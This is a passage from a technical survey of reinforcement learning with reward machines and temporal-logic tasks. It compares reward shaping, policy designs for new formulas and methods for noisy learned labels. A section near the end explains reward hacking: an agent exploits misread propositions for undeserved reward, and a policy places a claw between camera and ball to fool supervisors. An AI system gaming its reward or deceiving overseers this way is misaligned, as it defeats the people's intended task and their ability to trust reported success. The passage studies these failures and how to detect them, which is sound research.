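because each positive term except the last cancels the negative term that follows it. If the potential is 0 in terminal states, the sum for a completed episode is −Φ₀, whatever the agent did in between. Shaping lowers the return of every policy from that starting state by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

The guarantee requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The classical result also requires that the potential not change over time, as Bahrpeyma (2026) specifies in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Ground-Compose-Reinforce meets this second condition because it trains the primitive value functions before the task begins and then keeps them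 fixed.

The guarantee does not cover how fast the agent learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a line of lava with a single opening. A potential based on the shortest safe path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance was no better than no shaping, and it more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. The minimum rule could mislead an agent in a similar way, since it does not account for whether two conditions can hold in the same place.

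### Why Li and colleagues gave up the guarantee

In their experiments, Li and colleagues added v′ − v to the reward instead of the standard γv′ − v, where v is the potential before a step and v′ is the potential after it. They acknowledge that this loses some theoretical properties, but report that it worked significantly better in all cases. They left this difference unscaled in every task except Hold-Red-Box, where they multiplied it by 0.1. The repeated rewards in that task probably make its potentials much larger.

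With γ = 0.97, the difference from the standard formula is simple:

v′ − v = (0.97v′ − v) + 0.03v′.

The part in brackets is the standard shaping reward, and the remaining term is a bonus for being in high-valued states. Under the standard formula, an agent that stays at a potential of 0.5 loses 0.015 per step, and over an endless episode the discounted losses add up to 0.5. With v′ − v it loses nothing by staying, so it keeps the reward it earned by getting there.

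This matters most when the potential is too high. Take the layout from above, where the potential is 0.941 but the red triangle is ten steps away, and suppose the task is just to reach the red triangle for a reward of 1:

| | Walk straight to the red triangle | Stand still forever | Advantage of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.760 | 0 | 0.760 |
| Standard formula | −0.181 | −0.941 | 0.760 |
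| v′ − v | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 to 0.05 |

The last row is a range because the total depends on the potentials along the way. Walking is still better, but by a much smaller margin. In a larger grid with the red triangle 30 steps away, standing still could become better. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that bonuses given at each step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish.

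However, v′ − v is much safer than a bonus that only rewards progress. An agent that walks in a circle returns to its starting potential, so its gains and losses cancel exactly before discounting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus that rewarded every increase in potential but did not penalize decreases. An agent could collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth, and none of their 20 runs learned the task.

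*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also gives up the guarantee on purpose, by keeping nonzero potentials at the end of an episode. If only the goal gives a reward and terminal potentials are 0, every finite episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, however close the agent came. Nonzero terminal potentials give near misses a higher shaped return, but they may change the optimal policy.

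It is less clear why v′ − v worked better. One possible reason in DrawerWorld is that the primitive values use a discount of 0.9975, while the policy trains with 0.99. If the robot moves towards a box as efficiently as possible, v′ is v/0.9975. The standard formula with 0.99 then gives about −0.0075v for this step and −0.01v for standing still, so even the best step is penalized. With v′ − v, the rewards are about +0.0025v and 0. The gap between moving efficiently and standing still is the same, but progress now has a positive reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two discounts are equal in GeoGrid.

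### What the shaping contributed

Li and colleagues trained the same agent without shaping, with shaping on the machine state alone, and with the full method. The scores are average undiscounted returns over five runs, measured with the true labelling function. Loop and Hold-Red-Box allow repeated rewards, so their scores can exceed 1.

| Task | No shaping | Machine state alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
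| GeoGrid: Sequence | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Loop | 4.68 | 5.27 | 5.36 |
| GeoGrid: Logic | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GeoGrid: Safety | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DrawerWorld: Hold-Red-Box | 0 | 0 | 1538 |
| DrawerWorld: Pickup-Each-Box | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DrawerWorld: Show-Green-Box | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

In GeoGrid, almost all of the benefit of shaping comes from the machine state. The clearest example is Logic, where an agent without shaping gets a reward only after the sixth object. The machine-state value is 0.97⁶⁰, or 0.161, with six stages left and 0.218 with five left. With shaping, the agent therefore gains 0.057 at the first correct object. If it then visits an object too early, the episode ends and it loses the 0.218. Random moves often produce both outcomes, so the agent can learn from them without knowing how far away the next object is. The primitive value functions add nothing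 to the final score in Logic and only slightly speed up learning across GeoGrid as a whole.

In DrawerWorld, every score is 0 without the primitive value functions. Machine-state shaping would reward the first lift in Pickup-Each-Box, but the robot never lifts a box. With the full method, it completes the task in essentially every test episode, although no stored trajectory contains all three lifts.

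This is strong evidence that the potential has to depend on the environment state when propositions are hard to change, but weaker evidence for the particular design. The ablation does not compare v′ − v with the standard formula, or the minimum rule with a more accurate one, so we can't tell from the table how much either choice matters. The DrawerWorld result also depends on recordings in which a person steered the arm, because with random recordings the value function for "lifted" would be close to 0 everywhere.

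## Obtaining a policy by training on the task or reusing learned skills

The agent now has a shaped reward for its task but still needs a policy. It can train one after receiving the task, as Ground-Compose-Reinforce does, or do most of the learning beforehand.

### Training a new policy for each task

Li and colleagues train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that alternates between collecting episodes with the current policy and changing the policy slightly to favour actions that turned out better than expected. The policy network receives the state plus one extra input for each state of the reward machine. A policy for the three-triangle task therefore doesn't have the right inputs for the ten-state Logic task, and each new task starts with an untrained network.

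The labelling function and the primitive value functions do carry over, and both need little training compared with practice on the task itself. The three-triangle task takes 2.5 million steps of practice, five times as many as the whole grounding dataset contains. A simulator can run these steps quickly, but a physical robot that takes ten actions per second would need almost three days without a break.

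In return, the agent optimizes the task as a whole. Suppose the task is "red, then green" and the agent can go to a red circle or a red triangle. The circle is two steps away, and the nearest green object is nine steps beyond it. The triangle is three steps away, with a green object two steps beyond it. With γ = 0.97, going to the circle first is worth 0.97¹¹, or about 0.72, and going to the triangle first is worth 0.97⁵, or about 0.86. An agent that practises the whole task can learn to choose the triangle, even though it is farther away. PPO training aims for the best policy for the surrogate task but is not guaranteed to find it.

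This approach also needs no true labelling function after the pretraining, which sets it apart from nearly all of the faster alternatives.

### Training one policy on many formulas

When tasks arrive often, the designer can train a single policy on thousands of randomly chosen formulas and give it the current formula as an input. If the policy generalizes, the agent can start on a new formula without further training. The main design question is how to present the formula to the network.

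LTL2Action (Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2021) gives the policy the formula itself. After each step, a program replaces the formula with one for whatever remains to be done, as in the translation to an automaton. A graph neural network, which passes information along the connections of a graph, then encodes the formula's structure. The main drawback, as *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) points out, is that the policy has to learn from experience what operators such as "until" mean.

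DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate published in 2025, leaves the temporal operators to an automaton. A program searches the automaton for paths to success or, in endless tasks, to a cycle that contains an accepting state. It then describes each path as a sequence of truth assignments to reach and to avoid. For ¬blue U (red ∧ F green), the GeoGrid agent would receive this sequence:

1. Reach {red, triangle} or {red, circle}, and avoid {blue, triangle} and {blue, circle}.
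2. Reach {green, triangle} or {green, circle}, and avoid nothing.

The policy trains on such sequences, starting with easy ones. If the automaton has several possible paths, the agent follows the one with the highest learned value and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. Since the policy receives the whole sequence, it could learn to prefer the farther red object in the earlier example.

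### Pursuing one subgoal at a time

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that the policy should see only the next step of the path. Their method, GenZ-LTL, trains on single subgoals, each with one truth assignment to reach and a set of assignments to avoid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its subgoal and is then given a new subgoal. The episode ends if it enters a state with an assignment it must avoid. GeoGrid has seven possible assignments, so there are at most 7 × 2⁶ = 448 subgoals, and formulas with two or twelve stages draw on the same set.

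In DrawerWorld, the agent could practise only a tiny sample of the possible avoid sets. Even if the robot lifts at most one box and a lifted box is in neither drawer, the environment's propositions have 216 possible combinations, which allow more than 10⁶⁴ avoid sets for each target.

GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a constraint instead of subtracting a penalty. Let h be 1 in a forbidden state and −1 elsewhere. Besides the usual value V_r, the agent learns V_h(s), the highest value of h it will encounter from state s onwards. Training maximizes V_r subject to V_h ≤ 0, with a learned weight λ(s) that gives violations more weight in the states where they occur. When several subgoals are available, the agent chooses the one with the highest V_r(s) − λ(s)V_h(s). A penalty, such as the −1 in GeoGrid's Safety task, can leave risky attempts worthwhile. The constraint is meant to rule these out, although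 a trained network satisfies it only approximately.

Guo and colleagues compared the methods in two environments. LetterWorld is a 7 by 7 grid with two copies of each of 12 letters. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot moves among coloured regions and senses their distances with lidar. The letters and regions take random positions. Every method trained for 15 million steps, which took GenZ-LTL about three hours on one GPU. Each row of the table gives the average success rate on four formulas that the agents had not trained on.

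| Formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from the DeepLTL paper | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, harder | 24% | 76% | 95% |
| ZoneEnv, from the DeepLTL paper | 57% | 91% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, harder | 12% | 87% | 98% |

(The paper gives 12% for LTL2Action in the last row, although its rates on the four separate formulas average 16%.)

The size of these gaps should be read with some caution, because Guo and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and wrote the harder formulas, which have the longer sequences and stricter constraints that their method targets. They also made every agent take its most probable or average action, whereas the original DeepLTL experiments in LetterWorld sampled actions from the policy. With sampling, DeepLTL succeeds more often in LetterWorld but also violates more constraints.

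The advantage in safety looks more robust. In one endless ZoneEnv task, the agent must keep visiting blue and green regions and never touch yellow or magenta ones. GenZ-LTL violated this constraint in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL, and completed almost twice as many rounds. When a four-legged robot replaced the simple one, GenZ-LTL averaged 95% on the ZoneEnv formulas from the DeepLTL paper, compared with 9% for DeepLTL. This robot has to learn to walk without falling, and GenZ-LTL can treat a fall as another constraint violation.

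But an agent that sees only its next subgoal can make poor choices. On the ZoneEnv formulas from the DeepLTL paper, GenZ-LTL needed about 255 steps per success and DeepLTL about 220. In the example with two red objects, such an agent would go to the nearer circle and take 11 steps instead of 5. If the circle were behind a one-way door with no green object on the other side, the agent would never finish, although the task was possible. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail on satisfiable formulas for this reason.

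They do handle a simpler kind of dead end. In the task ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), the agent may head for an overlap of blue and green that doesn't exist. GenZ-LTL gives up on a subgoal that has taken somewhat longer than any did at the end of training, and then tries magenta. Switching is safe because the agent has been avoiding yellow throughout.

### Adding propositions without retraining

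In ZoneEnv, the robot has a separate set of lidar readings for each colour. For the subgoal "reach blue, avoid green and yellow", GenZ-LTL gives the network the blue readings as the "reach" input. For the "avoid" input, it merges the green and yellow readings by taking the shorter distance in each direction. These inputs don't identify the colours, so a new colour doesn't change the network's task.

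Guo and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of colours from four to ten without retraining:

| Propositions | Success | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 2% |
| 6 | 94% | 2% |
| 8 | 91% | 3% |
| 10 | 93% | 2% |

The result holds only if the agent observes each new proposition through the same kind of sensor as the old ones, up to a known transformation such as a rotation. A tenth colour meets this condition because it comes with its own lidar readings. Guo and colleagues describe propositions about the robot's speed or heading, which do not meet it, as an open challenge. By the same reasoning, adding the proposition "lifted" would not by itself enable a robot that has practised opening drawers to lift a box.

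The LetterWorld version marks each cell of the grid as "reach", "avoid" or neutral. GeoGrid's learned classifier labels only the agent's own cell, but a program could produce the same kind of map by placing the agent's marker in each of the 64 cells in turn and running the classifier on each resulting state. Nobody seems to have tried this, and there is no obvious equivalent for a robot arm.

### When many propositions hold at once

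DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL work with complete truth assignments. In GeoGrid, "red" is true in two of them, which is manageable. In DrawerWorld, "left drawer open" is true in at least 108, and a network that receives them as a list has to learn what they have in common.

Giuri and colleagues replace the lists with short Boolean formulas. For example, if the propositions are a, b, c and d, the four assignments {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} become a ∧ ¬c. Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so their program searches a prepared collection of simple ones and uses the full list if none fits. Each stage of the path then has one formula to satisfy and one to avoid. A graph network encodes the formulas, and a recurrent network combines the stages. An agent that has learned to reach a and to reach b can in principle use its knowledge of "and" to reach a ∧ b.

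They tested this in ChessWorld, where the agent is a white king on a chessboard with five kinds of black piece. The proposition "queen" is true on the queen's square and every square the queen attacks, so several propositions are often true at once. The new method had a higher success rate than DeepLTL on six of seven sets of finite tasks. Most differences were under four percentage points, but on one set the new method succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 69% for DeepLTL.

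The differences on endless tasks were larger but less reliable. Success rose from 40% to 86% on one set and from 36% to 77% on another, but fell from 96% to 93% on a third. On the first two sets, the standard deviation over five training runs was between 28 and 49 percentage points, so some runs must have failed almost completely.

A state in ChessWorld consists only of the king's square, so the other pieces have to stay in the same places. The agent can therefore learn one map of the board and reuse it for every formula. Guo and colleagues excluded FlatWorld from their tests partly because the version they considered has this weakness. The ChessWorld results are good evidence that the method handles new formulas, but they don't show whether it handles new layouts.

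The two papers disagree about how much of the task to give the policy at once, and neither tests the other's method. Giving it one subgoal at a time seems better for long tasks with independent stages, while giving it the whole sequence seems better for tasks where an early choice limits what is possible later. Whether to use Boolean formulas or lists is a separate choice, since a policy could also receive one subgoal at a time as a formula.

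All of these methods assume a given labelling function, both in training and while acting. Giuri and colleagues note that this function may be unknown when the agent sees only images, and leave learning it to future work. Pannacci and colleagues removed the assumption by learning the labels together with the policy from task rewards. A designer with a grounding dataset could train any of these policies with the learned function L̂, since training needs labels but doesn't require them to be correct. With L̂, the success rates above would be upper estimates at best.

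### Learning from formulas without practice

Li and colleagues tested whether a policy that takes an LTL formula as input could learn by imitating the stored trajectories, without practicing the task. For each trajectory, a program generated formulas that the trajectory satisfied, such as "visit red" or "visit red, then blue", and attached one at random. The policy then learned to predict the recorded actions from the formula and the history so far.

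On the three-triangle task, this policy averaged 0.04, the same as the random trajectories in its training data. On Safety, both averaged −0.84. These matching scores are expected if the policy successfully imitated random behaviour. A random walker reaches a red object by chance, so its actions contain little information about how to reach one. The DrawerWorld recordings do contain purposeful movements, but the policy scored 0 on every task there, probably because 350 trajectories were too few and none covered the harder combinations.

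### Combining stored value functions

Another option is to learn how to satisfy simple conditions and then combine the results by calculation. Ground-Compose-Reinforce already has some of what this needs. In GeoGrid, Fitted Q-Iteration learns the value of each action for each proposition, so an agent with the task "reach any red object" could take the action with the highest value for "red". On the robot arm, the networks predict only the values of states, so the agent would also need a model of where each action leads.

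For combined conditions such as "red and triangle", the minimum rule can mislead the agent. The Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman avoids this by applying the minimum and the maximum to each goal separately. It can also calculate the values for "not A" from stored values as Q_all + Q_none − Q_A, where Q_all is for a task that accepts every goal and Q_none is for one that accepts none.

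Suppose the task is "red and not triangle", as in Safety, and the red triangle is three steps away and the red circle is six steps away. Ending at a goal that the task rejects has a large negative value, −N.

| | Red triangle | Red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.913 | 0.833 |
| Triangle | 0.913 | −N |
| Not triangle | 0.913 − N − 0.913 = −N | 0.833 − N + N = 0.833 |
| Red and not triangle | −N | 0.833 |

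The agent goes to the circle, although the triangle is nearer. The agent needed no training on "not triangle", whereas Ground-Compose-Reinforce learns a separate value function for every negation.

The calculation is exact only if each action has a predictable result, the tasks differ only in which goals they reward, and each goal is either accepted or rejected, with no partial rewards. In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues extended this kind of composition to reward machines, so an agent can act on a new machine without further training. But Li and colleagues point out that this assumes a finite set of goal states, fixed in advance, can capture every task.

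Neither environment fits this assumption well. GeoGrid's objects move between episodes, so the agent can stand on the red triangle in an enormous number of states. A robot can hold a box at any height and with its arm in many positions.

One way to avoid the errors of the minimum rule is to use truth assignments as goals. GeoGrid has only seven, and every condition is either true or false of each. If moves are predictable, the value of a condition equals the highest value among the assignments that satisfy it, because the first state where the condition holds has exactly one assignment. Seven value functions would therefore cover every condition in the grid without these errors, while Ground-Compose-Reinforce uses ten and still has them. In DrawerWorld, the same approach would need at least 216 value functions, and most of those combinations probably never occur in 350 trajectories, so single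 propositions seem more sensible there.

Exact values for each condition still don't give the best policy for a sequence. An agent that follows these values one transition at a time would again choose the nearer red circle and reach the green object late. Guo and colleagues suggest the Boolean task algebra as a possible addition to GenZ-LTL, where it could make training on subgoals more efficient but would not solve this problem.

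### Pretraining for any reward

Offline zero-shot reinforcement learning goes further and prepares the agent for any reward function of the state. It relies on the fact that a policy's return depends on the reward only through how often the policy visits each state. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ after action a in state s. For any reward r, the value of the action is then

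Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. If a policy makes 0.8 discounted visits to red objects and 0.3 to blue ones, it earns 0.8 when red pays 1, and 0.5 when blue also costs 1. Nobody has to run the policy again to find this out.

To find a good policy and not just evaluate one, the agent learns a family of policies from the stored trajectories, each with its own code vector z. In one well-known version, the forward–backward representation, a network B(s) maps each state to a vector, and a second network F(s, a, z) predicts future visits as a vector in the same space. Given a reward function r, the agent computes z as the average of r(s)B(s) over the stored states, then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

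A grounding dataset seems well suited to this. For "red and triangle", the learned labelling function can mark every matching state among the 500,000 in the GeoGrid data, and computing the average takes very little time. The agent could then act immediately, without a true labelling function or practice.

A reward machine doesn't fit directly, because its reward also depends on the machine state, which is not part of the stored data. The designer could compute a separate z for each machine state, such as one for "reach the red triangle" in u₀, and switch to the matching z whenever the machine changes state. The agent would then again pursue one transition at a time.

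Constraints would also need care, since these methods count every visit. Suppose γ = 0.97, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays at its goal, and entering a forbidden cell gives a reward of −1. A safe path takes ten steps, and a path through the forbidden cell takes eight. Arriving two steps sooner adds about 1.5 to the return, more than the penalty, so the agent would break the rule. A reward machine can end the episode at the violation, so the agent would receive no reward at the goal. Without one, the designer would have to use a much larger penalty or explicitly tell the agent to stop.

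Li and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Giuri and colleagues review earlier work, but none of them mention a system that pretrains in this way and then takes its rewards from an automaton. The combination looks promising for GeoGrid, where random movements cover the grid well, but much harder for the robot arm. A more advanced offline method already did worse there than simple regression at learning 22 fixed value functions, and preparing for every possible reward is a more difficult problem.

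### Choosing an approach

The choice depends mostly on how many tasks the designer expects. At 2.5 million steps per task, training six separate policies takes as many steps as training one GenZ-LTL policy. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different environments, but a designer who expects dozens of navigation tasks should probably train one policy in advance. For a few manipulation tasks with learned propositions, training on each task is the only approach here with direct experimental support.

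| Approach | Before the task | After it arrives | What it can ensure | Labelling function | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy per task (Li and colleagues) | Labelled trajectories | Millions of steps of practice | Aims for the best policy on the whole surrogate task | Learned | A few tasks, cheap practice |
| One policy, whole sequence (DeepLTL, Giuri and colleagues) | Practice on many sequences | No training | Can plan ahead, no guarantee on new formulas | Given | Tasks where early choices matter |
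| One policy, one subgoal (Guo and colleagues) | Practice on many subgoals | No training | Few violations in tests, may miss a solution | Given | Long tasks with things to avoid |
| Stored value functions (Boolean task algebra, *Skill Machines*) | A value for every goal | A short calculation | Exact for one condition if the assumptions hold | Given, as a known set of goals | A small, fixed set of goals |
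| Offline pretraining for any reward | Large, varied dataset | An average over stored states | Nothing yet for automaton rewards | Could be learned | Research, or tasks without practice |

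## When the learned propositions are wrong

Suppose the GeoGrid agent has to visit the red, green and blue triangles in that order. In one layout, its classifier labels the red circle as both "red" and "triangle". The table shows an episode in which the agent steps on this circle first. The last column gives the reward the agent computes for itself.

| Step | Agent's cell | Learned labels | Agent's machine state | True machine state | Perceived reward |
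|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red circle | red, triangle | u₁ | u₀ | 0 |
| 6 | Green triangle | green, triangle | u₂ | u₀ | 0 |
| 11 | Blue triangle | blue, triangle | u₃ | u₀ | 1 |

Only the label at step 2 is wrong, but the agent's machine then applies the correct labels at steps 6 and 11 to the wrong stage. The machine has no transition back to u₀, so the episode ends with a perceived return of 1 and a true return of 0.

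Training then reinforces the mistake. If the correct route takes 16 steps, its discounted return is 0.97¹⁶, or about 0.61, while the return for the route through the circle is 0.97¹¹, or about 0.72, so PPO moves the policy towards the circle. Shaping adds to the problem, because the machine-state potential alone gives the agent an extra 0.143 for entering u₁.

The effect of a wrong label depends on the machine. In the Loop task, the blue triangle leads back to u₀, so one false label gives the agent one undeserved reward, and the two machines are then in the same state again. If the classifier misses the red triangle, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent loses a reward it should have received. Stepping off the triangle and back on doesn't help because the same environment state gets the same label. In the Safety task, missing a triangle lets the agent cross it without a penalty.

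### How errors accumulate

If each step has an independent probability p of a false positive, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, this chance is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. When p is 1%, it reaches 63% within 100 steps. p should include only false positives that trigger a transition from the current machine state.

However, a neural network's errors are not independent. Suppose the classifier mistakes the red circle for the red triangle whenever the circle is in a corner. Four of the 64 positions are corners, and a random walker is on the circle 1/64 of the time, so the false-positive rate is again about 0.1%. But the circle is in a corner in only 6% of episodes, so this error can affect at most 6% of them, compared with 9.5% if errors were independent.

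Optimization can make the result far worse than the formula predicts. The 0.1% is the fraction of states in the stored data that the classifier misclassifies, and training changes which states the robot reaches. Suppose the classifier outputs "red box lifted" when the gripper closes just beside the box. This may happen in only 0.1% of the recorded states, but the robot can do it in every episode, and probably sooner than it could lift the box. A policy that maximizes the perceived reward would then close the gripper beside the box in nearly every episode.

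The agent also has many chances to discover such an error. In GeoGrid it trains for 2.5 million steps. If 0.1% of states were misread, the agent would encounter about 2,500 misread states just by moving at random, and each could earn it an undeserved reward.

### Agents that exploited learned classifiers

This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to get reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward signal is flawed from cases where the environment has bugs or lacks constraints that its designers assumed. A misread proposition is a flaw in the reward signal.

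Robotics researchers encountered this problem when they trained classifiers to recognize success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy can reach states that are unlike the classifier's training examples but are still classified as successes. The severity depends strongly on the negative examples, and only a set that covers the whole state space would rule the problem out in advance. The deliberate failures in the DrawerWorld recordings serve as negative examples, but 350 trajectories cannot include every way to fail. In the 2019 method, the user instead labels a modest number of states during training.

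*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) looks for these errors before the agent acts. It generates hypothetical behaviour that the current reward model rates highly and asks for labels on it. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the comparison methods learned to treat moving up and to the right as good even beyond the goal. These queries reduced the share of neutral or unsafe states that the model classified as good, and the deployed agent performed the intended task.

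Human judgement can fail in the same way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that placed a claw between the camera and a ball. This looked like a grasp, so human supervisors gave it a high reward. The RM-VLM rule that a cube is in the drawer when it is not visible could fail similarly if the arm hid the cube from the camera.

Most of these classifiers judged the success of a whole task. An error in a proposition such as "lifted" affects every task that uses it, but correcting the error improves them all.

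### Keeping track of an uncertain machine state

More labels can remove many errors, but an agent that sees only part of its environment will sometimes have to guess. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for such an agent to estimate the state of its reward machine.

The simplest way to handle uncertain labels is to threshold each one, as Ground-Compose-Reinforce does. This discards the uncertainty, so with a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.51 has the same effect as 0.99.

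The second method keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every machine state. It updates the belief much as Neural Reward Machines do, weighting each possible transition by the probability of the labels that trigger it. If the agent is certainly in u₀ and sees an object that is the red triangle with probability 0.6, its belief becomes 0.4 for u₀ and 0.6 for u₁. This solution is incomplete because the update treats each look as new, independent evidence.

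Li and colleagues show the consequences with a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. It assigns one cell a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig there, 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, which reaches 0.97 at the tenth dig. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so digging again provides no new information and the belief should stay at 0.3.

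The third method predicts the machine state from the whole history. A recurrent network, trained on histories labeled with their true machine states, can learn that a second look at the same object adds no new information. In the small gold-mining grid, Li and colleagues used a simpler rule that updates the belief only on the first dig at each cell. This rule does not extend to continuous environments, where the agent rarely returns to exactly the same state.

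They also tested two environments with camera images. In one, a vehicle that reverses through an intersection cannot see the traffic light. In the other, a cleaning robot can't see which of three chores are already done until it enters the kitchen. The agents learned the following behaviours:

| Environment | Thresholding | Independent updates | Prediction from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several places |
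| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and finishes the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and finishes the chores |

Thresholding succeeds in the kitchen for the wrong reason. Each chore has a 1/3 probability of being done at the start, so the thresholding agent assumes that none is done and goes in to check. An agent that uses independent updates has little reason to go in, because its estimated probability that a given chore has been done at some point is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or 98% after ten.

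All these agents received true rewards during training, but their policies went wrong because their estimate of the machine state was misleading. In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the reward comes from the same faulty labels, so the agent gets no signal that could correct it. In a fourth environment, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and its classifier was least certain near the distance at which touching begins. All three methods learned effective policies there, which Li and colleagues attribute to the agent moving closer to the pillar, where the label was clearer. An agent that computes its own reward could instead stop at the first point the classifier labels as a touch.

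Agents that predicted the machine state from history performed about as well as an agent with the true labelling function in all four environments. A grounding dataset could supply the training examples, since running a new machine on the stored labels gives the true machine state at every step. But the network has to learn each machine separately, and it needs examples of the machine's later states. These are rare in the GeoGrid data and, for tasks with several boxes, missing from the DrawerWorld data. This method would therefore lose much of the advantage of learning propositions separately.

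GeoGrid's state is fully observable, so a perfect classifier would make all three methods exact there. Improving the classifier therefore seems the natural first remedy in GeoGrid, while predicting from history seems more useful when important facts are hidden.

### Learning a machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, handles the harder case in which the agent doesn't know the reward machine either. The agent has one yes/no sensor per proposition, with a fixed probability of reading yes when the proposition is present and of reading no when it is absent. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the proposition is present from the sensor's reading and how common the proposition is.

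A good sensor can still give weak evidence for something rare. In their example, coffee machines occupy 2 of 108 cells and the sensor is right 99% of the time in both cases. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is present is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

In GeoGrid, where the red triangle occupies one cell in 64, the same sensor would be right about 61% of the time when it reported the triangle.

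The experiments used confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%, where confidence is the probability that a detected proposition is really present. With coffee as rare as in the example, even 80% confidence requires a sensor that is about 99.5% accurate.

Prob-IRM alternates between training a policy and learning the machine:

1. The agent records the probability of each proposition at every step. The environment tells it, without error, when an episode ends and whether the agent has succeeded.
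2. From each recorded episode, the program draws ten possible sequences of definite labels. Sequences that it draws more often receive more weight.
3. A logic-based learning program searches for a small machine that explains most of the weighted sequences. It can ignore unlikely ones, so it does not have to fit every sensor error.
4. The policy trains with PPO, using the independent belief updates described above.
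5. If the machine's predictions of success and failure become too inaccurate on average, the program learns a new machine, and the policy starts again.

In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required proposition was noisy, except in one task where coffee and mail could come in either order and both sensors were noisy. Prob-IRM performed about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine on most tasks, in both an office grid and a continuous world of moving balls. The exception was visiting four places in order at 80% confidence, where one difficult set of maps lowered its average. An earlier method that assumes perfect labels did well in the office without noise but much worse with it.

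At 80% confidence, performance stayed high for sequences of up to three places, started to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each detection is independently right with probability 0.8, three detections are all right 51% of the time, but five only 33%. Longer sequences therefore give the program fewer clean examples from which to learn the machine.

Thresholding worked for the coffee task at 80% confidence when the threshold was 0.7. When it was 0.9, the agent rejected every detection and could not learn a machine. Updating a belief requires no threshold, but repeated looks are still a problem. When the agent stays in the coffee cell for two more steps, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96.

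This matters more because Prob-IRM computes the reward from the belief. For tasks that give a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the reward at each step is the increase in the belief in success minus the increase in the belief in failure. Suppose an object is the goal with probability 0.3. The first look gives a reward of 0.3 and the second gives 0.21, which brings the belief in success to 0.51. The agent then ends the episode because more than half of its belief is on a final state. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the overestimation but report that it had little practical effect in their experiments.

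The test closest to learned propositions replaced the artificial sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the obstacles that the agent had to avoid. Agents learned suboptimal policies with both the learned machine and the handwritten one, so a correct machine did not make up for poor classifiers, even with belief updates. Ground-Compose-Reinforce could have the same problem, because its machine is given but its classifier has to be learned. Prob-IRM also needs the environment to report success, which Ground-Compose-Reinforce is designed to do without.

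### Finding the faulty proposition

A designer can check a trained policy without labelling every state from its training. The following procedure uses a small sample of new episodes:

1. Compare the perceived and true returns. Record about 100 episodes, label their states independently of the classifier, and run the same machine on both sets of labels, leaving out the shaping rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. The comparison should be made for each episode, because an undeserved success and an overlooked one cancel out in the average. Even 100 episodes without a discrepancy are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. This check also can't find mistakes in the machine, which both returns share, or errors that the human labeller and the classifier both make.
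2. Inspect the states that triggered transitions. The three-triangle task has only three transitions per completed episode, so 100 episodes give at most 300 states to look at. Each comes with the propositions responsible, which makes a misread circle easy to spot. But an overlooked goal or hazard triggers no transition, so the designer should also examine some other states, especially those where the classifier's probability is near the threshold. A confident miss can still escape notice.
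3. Label new states that the policy visits. These should include the misread states, similar states in other layouts, and correct examples of the same proposition. Recordings from earlier in training are useful too, because the final policy may have settled on one error among several. States that no policy has reached remain unchecked.
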